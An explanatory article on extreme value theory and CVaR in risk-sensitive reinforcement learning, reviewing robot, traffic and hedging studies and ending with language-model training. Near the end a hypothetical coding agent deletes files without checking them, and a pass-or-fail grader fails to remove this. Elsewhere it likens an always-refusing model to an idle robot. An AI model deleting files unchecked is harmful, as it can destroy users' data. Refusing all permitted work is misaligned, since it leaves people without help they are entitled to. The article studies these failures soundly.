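Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. One of its standard methods, peaks over threshold, fits a curve to the amounts by which measurements exceed a chosen threshold, then extends the curve to values that nobody has observed.

Suppose the robot falls if it slides 60 cm, and engineers have measured its longest slide in each of 10,000 crossings. They choose a threshold of 10 cm, and the longest slide exceeds it in 200 crossings (2%). For each of these crossings, the excess is the length of the longest slide minus 10 cm.

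For a wide range of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The probability that an excess is greater than y is then

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the tail thins. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and values far beyond the data remain plausible. If ξ = 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, the tail stops at a finite maximum.

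The simplest way to fit the curve is to match the mean m and standard deviation s of the excesses, which gives ξ = (1 − m²/s²)/2 and σ = m(1 − ξ). If m is 5 cm and s is 5.59 cm, ξ is 0.1 and σ is 4.5 cm. A fall needs an excess of 50 cm, so the estimated fall rate is

0.02 × (1 + 0.1 × 50/4.5)^(−10) ≈ 0.000011,

or about 1 in 88,000. The longest slide in such a run would typically be around 40 cm, so the last 20 cm of the curve has no data under it.

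The same fit gives a tail average at risk levels where the sample has almost no data. If u is the threshold and r is the share of crossings above it, the average slide in the worst α of crossings is

u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + ((r/α)^ξ − 1)/ξ].

At α = 0.0001 this comes to about 50 cm. If the return were minus the slide in centimetres, CVaR would be about −50. An estimate from the sample alone would use only one of the 10,000 crossings.

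Small changes in the data can change the extrapolation greatly. The next table keeps the mean excess at 5 cm and varies only the standard deviation.

| Standard deviation of excesses | ξ | Estimated fall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 cm | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5.0 cm | 0 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 5.6 cm | 0.1 | 1 in 88,000 |
| 6.5 cm | 0.2 | 1 in 26,000 |

With 200 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.09, so the data could not reliably distinguish between adjacent rows among the lower three. The method gives a rough order of magnitude here, which is still more informative than an estimate of zero.

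Lowering the threshold provides more excesses, but the Pareto approximation may not hold so far from the tail. Raising it has the opposite effect. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) automates the choice of threshold because training has to repeat it many times. The procedure tests the fit at 20 thresholds, from the 79th to the 98th percentile, and looks for the lowest one above which the fit remains acceptable.

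### From near misses to crash risk

This method is useful to traffic engineers because drivers can misjudge gaps at an intersection for years before enough crashes occur to show up in the statistics (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026, *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*).

Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, estimated short-term crash risk at 28 sites along Biscayne Boulevard in Miami, using vehicle movements from the Argoverse-2 self-driving dataset. They represented each vehicle as a rectangle and projected it forward, assuming constant steering angle and acceleration. The time-to-collision was the time until the rectangle touched another or reached a curb or median. This handles turning and crossing vehicles better than the usual calculation, which assumes straight paths and constant speeds.

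Anis and colleagues used the lowest time-to-collision in each window of interaction rather than a threshold. Measurements a fraction of a second apart belong to the same encounter, so treating each one as separate evidence would count the same near miss repeatedly. They fitted the lowest values with a generalised extreme value distribution, which plays the same role for the extremes of blocks of data as the Pareto distribution does for excesses over a threshold. The crash risk is the fitted probability that the time-to-collision falls below a critical value.

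The distribution's parameters varied between sites and with conditions such as relative speed and distance. A hierarchical Bayesian model used data from other sites to inform the estimates for sites with little data. This improved a standard measure of fit by up to 7.5% for encounters between vehicles and 3.1% for encounters with curbs and medians, compared with models whose parameters were the same everywhere.

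Anis and colleagues checked the predictions with the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Encounter | Road segments | Intersections |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| With curbs or medians | 0.79 | 0.75 |

These values show that the model ranks situations well, but not whether its probabilities are too high or too low, since multiplying every estimated crash risk by ten would leave the AUC unchanged. A test of the extrapolation would compare the predicted number of crashes with the number recorded at the same sites over several years.

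The quality of the measurements also matters. The collision check that Anis and colleagues describe compares the corners of the two vehicles, so it could miss a car heading for the middle of another car's door. Salah and colleagues warn that a roadside system can detect vehicles accurately and still produce unstable tracks, for instance when it confuses two vehicles that pass behind a truck. Such errors are especially harmful because extreme value methods rely on the most extreme measurements. A tracking error that briefly puts two cars in the same place could be recorded as the worst near miss in the data.

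### A Pareto tail in the critic

Extreme value theory can also guide training. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Extreme Valued Actor-Critic (EVAC), which adds a Pareto tail to a quantile critic. The critic learns most of the value distribution in the usual way, but models the worst 4% of returns with a generalised Pareto distribution whose scale and shape depend on the state and action. When the algorithm samples future returns for a training target, it draws from this tail 4% of the time. The actor maximises the CVaR of the combined distribution.

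The paper's theoretical argument is that a Pareto tail makes estimates of extreme quantiles less noisy. For the worst 1% of returns, its formula gives a variance 33 times smaller than that of ordinary quantile regression. But the formula assumes that both methods use the same number of samples, and the Pareto fit uses only the 4% of returns that fall in the tail. Correcting for that reduces the factor to about 1.3. A Pareto fit can still reduce noise because it has only two parameters and every return in the tail helps to estimate them, but the formula does not measure that benefit.

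In the experiments, simulated walking robots had a 5% chance per step of losing 30 or 50 points whenever they moved too fast or leaned too far. Another simulated robot had to reach a goal in a flat arena, with a 5% or 3% chance of similar penalties in marked hazards. The three baselines also learned quantiles but had no Pareto tail. The table gives averages over five trained agents, and its two baseline columns may refer to different methods.

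| Task | Time in risky states, EVAC | Time in risky states, safest baseline | Reward, EVAC | Reward, highest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.9% | 16.6% | 1,502 | 1,522 |
| Hopper | 3.7% | 11.1% | 257 | 374 |
| Walker | 3.0% | 14.8% | 173 | 588 |
| One large hazard | 0% | 10.9% | 5.71 | 5.55 |
| Several small hazards | 2.6% | 12.9% | 5.61 | 5.51 |

EVAC spent much less time in risky states in all five tasks, but earned considerably less reward in Hopper and Walker. The penalties were hardly rare, since a robot that spends 50 steps in a region with a 5% penalty rate has a 92% chance of at least one penalty. The results therefore support EVAC for occasional penalties, but not for disasters that are absent from the training data. EVAC also fits its Pareto tail to samples from the critic's own lowest quantiles, so the fit has little to extrapolate from if the critic has learned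 nothing about the danger.

### Policy gradients with an extrapolated tail

Davar and colleagues apply the Pareto fit to whole episodes instead. Their algorithm, POTPG, runs a batch of episodes, fits the tail of the total costs and computes CVaR from the fit. It then changes each policy parameter slightly, one at a time, and repeats the estimate to see whether CVaR improves. Each repetition uses the same threshold and random numbers, so differences in the estimates come from the policy rather than luck. If no threshold gives an acceptable fit, the algorithm uses the ordinary sample average.

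The first test was an ideal case for the extrapolation because costs followed an exact Pareto distribution, as the method assumes. A single policy parameter determined the distribution's scale. At α = 0.002, the ordinary estimate had only four observations to use from a batch of 2,000 episodes. POTPG approached the best parameter faster for all three tail shapes tested, with the largest advantage for the heaviest tail.

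The second test was more realistic. A bank has sold an option, which obliges it to pay out if a share price rises, and it trades every week for half a year to offset the risk. The agent chose only the fraction of a particular risk to hedge. Davar and colleagues simulated a million outcomes for each of several fractions and found that the best one at α = 0.001 was about 0.60. Over 100 runs, POTPG had clearly lower errors than the ordinary estimate. The gap was wider with 1,000 simulated price paths per update than with 10,000. With 1,000, the ordinary estimate relies on about one path. Neither method settled on the true optimum.

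Changing parameters one at a time is impractical for a neural network with thousands of them. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) instead calculates the gradient for all parameters at once, which is possible because the formulas for ξ and σ are smooth functions of the excesses. The algorithm still selects the threshold by statistical tests and holds it fixed while calculating the gradient. The method requires losses that change smoothly with the policy's parameters, as they do in a market simulation but not in a task where a robot either falls or reaches the goal.

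They trained two versions of a network with four hidden layers to hedge an option against rare upward jumps in the share price. The simulated price jumps once every ten years on average, so about one in 40 three-month episodes contains a jump. One version minimised the ordinary estimate of CVaR at α = 0.001, and the other minimised the extrapolated estimate. The table gives their hedging losses, with gains shown as negative, in 100,000 ordinary episodes and in 3,000 episodes in which the option's payout was among the highest 0.1%.

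| Hedging loss | Ordinary episodes, sample CVaR | Ordinary episodes, Pareto fit | Extreme episodes, sample CVaR | Extreme episodes, Pareto fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Maximum | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The Pareto version lost much less in extreme markets and performed about the same otherwise. But in a comparison with four runs of each objective, the two had reached similar CVaRs on validation data after about 20 of 50 training rounds. The extreme episodes are those with the largest payouts, which aren't necessarily the ones where a given policy loses most. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution against taking the table to mean that overall risk fell by as much.

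The advantage in extreme markets persisted across training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths. This shows that the method works with less data, but scarce data may not be the only reason for the gap. If it were, eight times as many paths should have helped the ordinary version catch up.

### A safety margin from the tail

Extreme Value Policy Optimization (EVO), which Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the ICML conference, applies the Pareto fit to a separate cost with a limit. Standard constrained methods keep the average cost below the limit, so many individual episodes can exceed it. EVO fits a Pareto distribution to the costs above the average and requires

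average cost + a high quantile of the excess ≤ limit.

The margin grows and shrinks with the severity of bad episodes. EVO also replays experiences more often if their reward or cost is far out in the tail.

Gao and colleagues compared EVO with four methods, including CPO, which limits the average cost, and WCSAC, which assumes that costs follow a bell curve. In four tasks a robot had to navigate, and in four others it had to run without exceeding a speed limit. Each method was trained six times per task, for ten million steps each time, with a cost limit of 25. In the navigation tasks, EVO's average cost soon fell below the limit and stayed there, and its return was comparable to CPO's. Gao and colleagues also designed a score that divides average return by the rate of violations during training. EVO had the highest score in seven of the eight tasks. Its lead was large in one navigation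 task (0.275 against 0.192 for the next best) but small in most of the running tasks.

The main experiments fitted the tail to only 20 samples, and in one task 10 were enough to satisfy the limit. The fit took under ten seconds in a training run of about 12 hours. With 20 excesses, however, the standard error of ξ is around 0.25, far too large to estimate the rate of a rare disaster. The average cost is also a low threshold for a theory about extremes, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme and normal costs are close together. EVO's Pareto term is therefore better understood as an adjustable safety margin than as an estimate of catastrophic risk. The margin does seem useful, since replacing it with a constant quantile constraint produced an agent that still respected the limit but performed worse at its task.

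### Learning where an agent fails

Uesato and colleagues made real failures easier to find instead of extrapolating to them. An agent fails often early in training, so they used those failures to train a network that predicts the probability of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of the road or the humanoid's initial posture. The network also receives information about the version of the agent, including how far its training had progressed, so it can learn from weak agents which starts are difficult and apply this to a strong one.

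To find a failure, the method draws many random starts, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails. The table shows the median number of episodes needed across five agents.

| Task | Random testing | Failure predictor | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

Rerunning the humanoid from starts that had caused failures in training took a median of 10,000 episodes to find another failure, so most of the improvement came from learning what made a start dangerous.

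Finding a failure doesn't show how common failures are, because the test deliberately favors difficult starts. To estimate the rate, Uesato and colleagues use importance sampling, which tests risky starts more often and gives each failure there a smaller weight. The best frequency for sampling a start is proportional to its natural frequency times the square root of its failure probability.

Suppose the rock on the improved ledge is wet in 1% of crossings and dry in the rest, and the robot falls in 1 in 1,000 wet crossings and 1 in a million dry ones. The overall fall rate is about 1 in 91,000. The square-root rule would make 24% of the test crossings wet. The robot would then fall about once in 4,100 tests, and each fall on wet rock would count as 0.04 of a fall in the estimate. The estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is inaccurate, provided the predictor never rules out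 a start that can lead to failure.

Davar and colleagues mention importance sampling as an alternative to extreme value theory, but object that it requires knowing in which direction to shift the conditions. A failure predictor can supply that direction. CeSoR (2022) uses a related idea during training by oversampling hard conditions. Importance sampling and CeSoR both need control over the starting conditions, whereas a Pareto fit needs only measurements.

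### When extrapolation fails

Slide lengths contain no information about falls that don't begin with a slide. Suppose part of the ledge also collapses without warning in 1 of 20,000 crossings. A run of 10,000 crossings has a 61% chance of containing no collapse, and the Pareto estimate would remain at 1 in 88,000, but the true rate of falls would be about 1 in 16,000. A good fit to the slides would not reveal this error. Anis and colleagues found similar differences in traffic. On road segments, relative speed, distance and deceleration all affected the risk of collisions between vehicles, while distance was the main factor in the risk of hitting curbs and medians. A model fitted only to encounters between cars would have missed the risk from curbs and medians.

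The method also needs a continuous measurement. If every fall returns −1, every time-out 0 and every success 1, the returns have no tail to extend. The excesses over a threshold may all be identical, which makes their standard deviation zero, and the formula for ξ then divides by zero. POTPG would fall back on the sample average, which doesn't account for a disaster that has not occurred. The designer therefore has to measure something like the slide length or the distance to an obstacle, the same kind of quantity that closeness costs use. The designer also has to set the severity of a disaster, because the Pareto fit estimates only its probability. For example, if a fall is scored at −999, a fall rate of 1 in 88,000 lowers the mean return by about 0.011.

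Training makes the tail harder to estimate because each policy update changes it. POTPG collects new episodes for every update, which takes a lot of sampling. EVO reuses old episodes and multiplies each old cost by the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. This gives the right average but can distort the tail. If the new policy is twice as likely to take an action that led to a cost of 30, the estimate should count that cost twice. EVO instead records a single cost of 60, which may never have occurred.

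An agent can also learn to lower its estimated failure rate without becoming safer. Suppose the robot learns to grab a handhold whenever it slips. Most slides now stop within a few centimetres, and the estimated fall rate drops almost to zero. But if a handhold occasionally breaks, the robot falls at once, without a series of longer and longer slides as warning. A failure predictor trained on earlier versions of the robot would have a similar problem, since those versions never used handholds and fell mainly on wet rock. Importance sampling could still estimate the new fall rate correctly on average, but it might need more crossings than random testing because it would concentrate on wet rock.

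## When caution costs too much

A robot that never sets out across the ravine never falls, much as a language model that refuses every request avoids harm. But the robot runs out of time in every episode and scores 0, while the detour gets it across in 95% of episodes. The mean return is clearly higher for the detour than for standing still, but CVaR can be the same for both, especially when a designer lowers α to guard against falls.

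### Indifference above the tail

With a fall scored as −1 and α = 0.03, the worst 3% of episodes on the detour are all time-outs, so its CVaR is 0, the same as for standing still. The ledge's CVaR is about −0.33, because falls make up two-thirds of its tail. An agent trained on this objective learns to avoid the ledge but gains nothing by taking the detour instead of standing still. Extra successes on the detour would raise its CVaR only once its time-out rate dropped below 3%.

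Changing α does not solve the problem. The detour scores higher than standing still only when α is above 0.05, because the tail then includes some successes. But at those values the ledge scores higher than the detour. When a fall returns −1, no value of α makes the detour the single best choice. If a fall returns less than −1.5, some values of α do make it the best choice, but maximizing the mean also selects the detour in that case.

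*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) shows that several policies can share the best possible CVaR and that a well-known algorithm chooses a needlessly cautious one. The algorithm, from *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015), uses the decomposition that divides the risk level between states. Where the adversary assigns a state zero probability, the remaining risk level is zero, and the algorithm optimizes for the worst possible outcome from that state onward. This caution is unnecessary because a range of outcomes there would leave CVaR unchanged.

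Suppose α is 0.1 and an unavoidable fault makes 10% of episodes return −3. The robot's choices in the other 90% then have no effect on CVaR, as in Bäuerle and Ott's example. The algorithm still rejects the ledge, where the worst return is −1, but it treats the detour and standing still as equally good, since the worst return of each is 0.

Rigter and colleagues instead choose the policy with the highest mean among those with the best CVaR. At the ravine with α = 0.03 and no fault, this rule selects the detour. But with the fault, falls lie outside the tail, so the rule selects the ledge for its higher mean (0.96 against 0.95). The rule gives the robot a reason to try, but it prevents falls only when the tail includes them.

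Rigter and colleagues report better average results with no loss of CVaR in four test domains, including route planning with travel times based on real traffic sensors. Their method extends the decomposition for which Hau and colleagues found a counterexample, so it may not find the best CVaR in every problem.

### Planning for exaggerated failure rates

The adversarial form of CVaR explains why the detour can look worthless. For a fixed policy, Chow and colleagues prove that CVaR equals the mean return under an adversary who can change the probabilities at every step. If δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the factors by which the adversary multiplies the probabilities along an episode, their product must satisfy

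δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ 1/α.

At α = 0.03, the limit is about 33. On the ledge, the adversary can multiply the chance of a slip by 6.67, from 10% to 66.7%, and the chance that a slip ends in a fall by 5, from 20% to 100%. Two-thirds of crossings then end in a fall, and the mean is −0.33, which matches the CVaR. On the detour, a factor of 20 is enough to raise the time-out rate from 5% to 100%, so the agent plans as if every detour will time out.

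CVaR treats a failure as certain if its probability is at least α. In the server-allocation test, demand peaked in about 1.4% of episodes and α was 0.01, so the CVaR agent had to plan as if every episode contained a peak. Nested CVaR is often even more cautious.

Chow and colleagues present this pessimism as an advantage because it protects against errors in the model as well as bad luck. But the adversary can exaggerate every type of failure, including those whose rates the designer knows well. Suppose rain makes falls 2.5 times as common on the ledge, which lowers its mean from 0.96 to 0.90. The detour, with a mean of 0.95, is then better. A designer who foresees an error of this size might choose α = 1/2.5 = 0.4. The ledge then scores 0.90, which matches its mean in the rain, but the detour scores only 0.875 because the adversary also raises its time-out rate to 12.5%. CVaR therefore selects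 the ledge, even though the detour would score higher if the adversary could change only the fall rate.

### Adjusting a robot's risk level

In *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) measured the drawbacks of caution on a wheeled robot. A cautious policy may suit a corridor full of pedestrians but fail to get through a narrow passage, and training a separate agent for each setting takes time. Their algorithm, RC-DSAC, gives the actor and critic the risk level as an extra input. It draws a new level for each training episode, so an operator can later adjust the robot's caution without retraining.

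In simulation, the robot earned 10 points for reaching a goal and lost 10 for a collision, with smaller rewards for steady progress. Each time it reached a goal it received a new one, until the episode ended after 1,000 steps. The researchers compared RC-DSAC with a risk-neutral agent that had an adjustable collision penalty. They tested two sensor settings: a narrow view ahead, and a sparse view with widely spaced readings all around. The table gives per-episode averages over 500 episodes in environments not used in training.

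| Agent | Collisions, narrow | Reward, narrow | Collisions, sparse | Reward, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-DSAC, α = 1 | 1.15 | 459 | 0.55 | 505 |
| RC-DSAC, α = 0.75 | 0.81 | 452 | 0.42 | 508 |
| RC-DSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.59 | 451 | 0.29 | 512 |
| RC-DSAC, α = 0.25 | 0.67 | 404 | 0.19 | 488 |
| RC-DSAC, power-law criterion | 0.58 | 515 | 0.21 | 482 |
| Risk-neutral, penalty of 10 | 1.60 | 494 | 1.23 | 491 |
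| Risk-neutral, penalty of 20 | 1.58 | 488 | 0.81 | 506 |

Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 roughly halved collisions and hardly changed the reward. Lowering it further to 0.25 cut collisions by about a third with the sparse view, but also cut the reward by 24 points. With the narrow view, it cut the reward by 47 points without reducing collisions.

Doubling the collision penalty made almost no difference with the narrow view but cut collisions by about a third with the sparse view. Choi and colleagues suggest that risk-aware distributional methods can work better than raising the penalty. However, RC-DSAC had fewer collisions than the risk-neutral agents even at α = 1, where it is also risk-neutral, so something else in its training accounts for part of the difference. The larger penalty was only about 4% of a typical episode's reward, so the experiment does not show what a severe penalty would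 do.

The power-law criterion has no cut-off between the tail and the rest of the distribution. It gives the return at quantile level τ a weight of

(1 − β)(1 − τ)^(−β),

where β is negative and lower values mean more caution. At β = −1, the setting in the table, the weight falls steadily from 2 for the worst returns to 0 for the best. With the narrow view, this criterion earned much more than CVaR at α = 0.5, with about the same number of collisions. It had no such advantage with the sparse view. At the ravine, a much more cautious setting of β = −19 gives the detour 0.36, the ledge 0.34 and standing still 0, a ranking that CVaR cannot produce when a fall returns −1.

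Choi and colleagues also tested the agents on a real robot, with one run in each direction along a 53.7-metre office course. The standard soft actor-critic agent, which ignores risk, collided five times in total. Two distributional agents, each trained for a single value of α, had no collisions. The one trained for α = 0.25 took 141 and 128 seconds, and the one trained for α = 0.75 took 104 and 114 seconds. The extra caution at α = 0.25 had no visible benefit, though two runs per agent are too few to detect a small difference in safety.

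### Better detection or more false alarms

A system can catch more dangerous situations by getting better at telling them from safe ones or by raising the alarm more often. In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, Ferzana (2026) separates these two effects for a program that warns when a robot may run into trouble within the next five seconds.

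Ferzana assigned a cost of 1 to straying from the route, 5 to a near miss (coming within 0.8 metres of an obstacle) and 25 to a collision. Each training example had a weight of 1 + λc, where c is the cost of the coming failure and λ was set to 2. An adaptive version raised both c and λ when the robot was close to an obstacle or had unreliable sensor readings. It also raised c when the robot was moving fast.

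The following results are for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Missed cost is the total cost of the failures it did not predict.

| Training method | Near misses caught | False-alarm rate | Missed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No severity weights | 85.1% | 14.3% | 1,940 |
| No severity weights, lower alarm threshold | 91.8% | 23.7% | 1,044 |
| Fixed severity weights | 98.5% | 33.3% | 313 |
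| Adaptive severity, fixed λ | 99.5% | 40.4% | 160 |
| Adaptive severity and λ | 99.8% | 49.9% | 82 |

The full adaptive version cut the missed cost from 313 to 82, but it also raised false alarms in half of all safe periods. Ferzana then used separate episodes to set alarm thresholds that gave both versions a false-alarm rate of about 33%. At those thresholds, the missed cost was 318 with fixed weights and 306 with adaptive ones, so almost all of the earlier improvement came from a more cautious threshold.

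A better classifier made much more difference. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a missed cost of 72 without any severity weights. Its precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of about 2%, so it did distinguish danger from safety better.

The main simulation contained no collisions, so Ferzana ran another 600 episodes with a less careful controller, and 108 of them ended in a collision. The adaptive version caught 98.4% of the warning periods before collisions, and fixed weights caught 96.6%. But the adaptive version's false-alarm rate was 80%, compared with 41% for fixed weights. An alarm that sounded at random 80% of the time would catch about 80% of collisions. Ferzana recommends the fixed weights for most uses.

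The same check applies to any claim that a method separates near misses from safe runs. In 1,000 ledge crossings, the robot slips 100 times and falls after 20 of those slips. Stopping half of all crossings at random would prevent about 10 falls and block 490 successful crossings. If the robot could be rescued after a slip, stopping it at half of the slips would also prevent about 10 falls but would block only 40 successes, because this method, unlike random stopping, uses information about danger.

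Task performance can show whether a reinforcement learning method is merely more cautious. EVAC's simulated walker spent less time in risky states than the baselines but earned far less reward, so it may only have been more cautious. RACER had fewer rollovers than soft actor-critic and also drove faster, which is hard to explain by caution alone.

### Safety without lower success

*Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) also reports better performance from a risk-averse agent. The agent, a simulated robot, had to reach as many goals as possible while avoiding obstacles and restricted areas. Its intended objective, restated in terms of returns, is the mean task return minus λ times the average violation cost in the worst episodes.

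Over 100 test episodes, the risk-averse agent reached 448 goals, compared with 239 for an agent without a safety term and 329 for one that penalised average violations. The abstract also claims fewer collisions, but the results contain no collision counts. The average violation costs were 0.05, 0.05 and 0.06, so the evidence for greater safety is weak.

It is also unclear how the risk term improved the policy. The algorithm calculates it from stored violation costs, which do not depend on the network's current parameters, so the term as written contributes no gradient for updating them. The agents trained for the worst 10% and the worst 5% both reached exactly 448 goals, which suggests the risk level had little effect.

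Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, divide the work between two controllers. The emergency controller tries to keep the system in a set of safe states, while the regular controller minimises the average task cost. The emergency controller maximises the long-run rate

lim (1/n) log P(no unsafe state in n steps),

which Lin and colleagues convert into an exponential criterion.

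If the robot crossed the ravine repeatedly, this rate on the ledge would be log 0.98, or about −0.02 per crossing. It would be 0 for both the detour and standing still, because a time-out is not an unsafe state. The regular controller could then choose the detour for its better task performance. Breaking CVaR's ties by the mean has much the same effect.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on a five-by-five grid and a simplified car-navigation task, with 100 training runs each. The final policies had no chance of entering an unsafe state within 60 decisions and a substantial chance of reaching the goal. Two earlier methods were less likely to reach the goal and had a high chance of entering an unsafe state.

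The zero violation rate depends heavily on an action called Shield, which blocks any move into an unsafe state by keeping the agent where it is. The emergency controller only had to learn to use it. The earlier methods had the same action but did not use it reliably, so the comparison does show an advantage in learning. But a robot that has already slipped on a ledge may have no action that keeps it in place.

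The models were also small, with 23 states in the grid and 170 in the car task. The safety guarantee covers the policy that learning would eventually reach, but not exploration during training. The car task violates one of the theory's assumptions. These experiments show that safety doesn't have to reduce success when a safe way to the goal exists, but they don't test how well the method detects rare or unfamiliar dangers.

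### Ways to limit the cost

A designer can keep some of CVaR's protection while still rewarding success. The table compares several options at the ravine with α = 0.03. A fall scores −1 in the first three options, while in the last it scores 0 and is recorded as a separate cost of 1.

| Objective | Ledge | Detour | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR alone | −0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% mean, 10% CVaR | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0 |
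| Mean, if CVaR is at least 0 | Not allowed | 0.95 | 0 |
| Mean return minus 0.1 × average fall cost in the worst 3% | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0 |

Mixing the mean with CVaR favors the detour when CVaR has between about 3% and 100% of the weight. But the required weight depends on how well the detour performs. If it succeeded in only 60% of episodes, CVaR would need more than half the weight to keep the robot off the ledge. Rigter and colleagues object that a mixture can give up some protection in the tail for a better average.

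A CVaR constraint prevents this trade when it would push CVaR below a fixed limit, but the designer has to set the limit well. A minimum CVaR of 0 leads to the detour, while a minimum of −0.4 allows the ledge, which has the higher mean. A minimum of 0.1 rules out all three policies. Rigter and colleagues note that it may be hard to find an achievable limit that produces the intended caution.

Measuring the tail of the fall cost separately avoids unnecessary caution about time-outs. The detour and standing still both have a fall cost of 0, so they are compared by mean return. As with severity weights, the designer has to identify the harmful outcomes.

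Adjustable risk levels let an operator reduce caution where it prevents useful work, but CVaR at too low a level still does not count improvements outside the worst outcomes. A single policy also may not be best for every starting level if it observes only the state and the current risk level, which changes during the episode. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* gives an example in which episodes that start at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 can all reach the same state with a current level of 0.5, but each then requires a different action. RC-DSAC avoids this conflict by keeping its level fixed throughout the episode, but it judges each action by its CVaR from the current state, which can miss the best policy for the whole episode.

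### Choosing α

If the disaster rate is unknown, the designer can start with the highest rate that would be acceptable and extend Knox and colleagues' comparison with standing still to CVaR. If a success returns 1 and a fall returns −L, a route whose only failures are falls has a higher CVaR than standing still when its fall rate is below

α/(1 + L).

A route that fails only by timing out scores higher than standing still if its time-out rate is below α. Several combinations of α and L therefore give the same limit on falls but very different limits on time-outs.

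| α | Return for a fall | Fall rate must be below | Time-out rate must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −99 | 1% | 100% |
| 0.1 | −9 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.02 | −1 | 1% | 2% |

The detour, with its 5% time-out rate, scores higher than standing still in the first two rows but not in the third. If the designer can give falls their own return, a larger penalty with a moderate α protects equally well against falls and keeps an incentive to attempt the task. A small α makes more sense when the designer can only rank the outcomes.

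The larger penalty doesn't necessarily make the estimates noisier. For a route with a fall rate just under 1% and no other failures, the standard error of the estimated score after n crossings is about 10/√n in all three rows. At α = 1 the noise comes from the penalty of 99, and at α = 0.02 it comes from dividing the shortfall by α.

Lowering α cannot protect against a disaster missing from the data, because an estimated fall rate of zero stays zero when multiplied. The designer can instead compare the routes using the highest fall rate that is plausible given the data, which is about 1% after 300 crossings without a fall and about 0.1% after 3,000. This approach becomes less cautious as the robot collects more data, whereas a fixed α keeps allowing the same exaggeration of known failure rates.

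## Tail-risk training of language models and agents

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) treat this as a reinforcement learning problem in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the episode is the whole response. The reward is normally terminal, meaning it comes only at the end, like the robot's at the ravine.

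The reward has two common sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. Training then maximises the mean of

r(x, y) − k log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)),

where r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model as it was before. The second term, with its strength k, penalises drift away from the original model. On average it equals k times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. For mathematics or programming, a program can replace the reward model by checking the answer and returning pass or fail.

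### Pass-or-fail checkers

With pass-or-fail returns, every monotone, law-invariant criterion ranks policies by their success rate, apart from ties. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) reach a similar conclusion about algorithms that sample several answers to a question, give each answer a weight, and change the model to make answers with positive weights more likely. They prove that several popular choices of weights maximise the average of h(p) over all questions, where p is the probability of a correct answer and h is an increasing function.

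The table lists three such algorithms and, for comparison, CVaR applied to each question separately. The slope of h shows how much weight training gives a question at a given success rate.

| Method | h(p) | Slope at p = 0.5 | Slope at p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE (correct answers weigh 1, others 0) | p | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling (learns only from correct answers) | about log p | 2 | 1.02 |
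| GRPO (divides by the spread of rewards in the group) | about 2 arcsin √p | 2 | 7.1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/0.05) | 0 | 20 |

CVaR ignores any question that the model answers correctly less than 95% of the time, another case of the tail barrier. The other three algorithms differ in how they weigh success on one question against success on another. Rejection sampling, for example, scores success rates of 50% and 50% on two questions higher than rates of 90% and 15%, although the second pair has the higher mean. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transform h of the success rate p over p itself. A flexible enough model has the same optimum under all three algorithms, which is to answer every question correctly every time.

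No choice of h can distinguish a harmless failure from a catastrophe, or one success from another, because h depends only on p. For successes, *The Invisible Leash* (2025) shows that, with a pass-or-fail reward and a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor.

Suppose a coding agent has to free some disk space. In 90% of its attempts, it checks each file before deleting it. In 8%, it deletes files unchecked but happens to spare everything important, and in the other 2% it deletes something important. If the grader tests only whether the important files survive, training can remove the 2% but leave the ratio of careful to lucky attempts at 90 to 8. Lucky attempts then rise slightly to 8.2% of the total, and deleting files unchecked could destroy important ones on another machine.

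### Scoring abstentions and false answers differently

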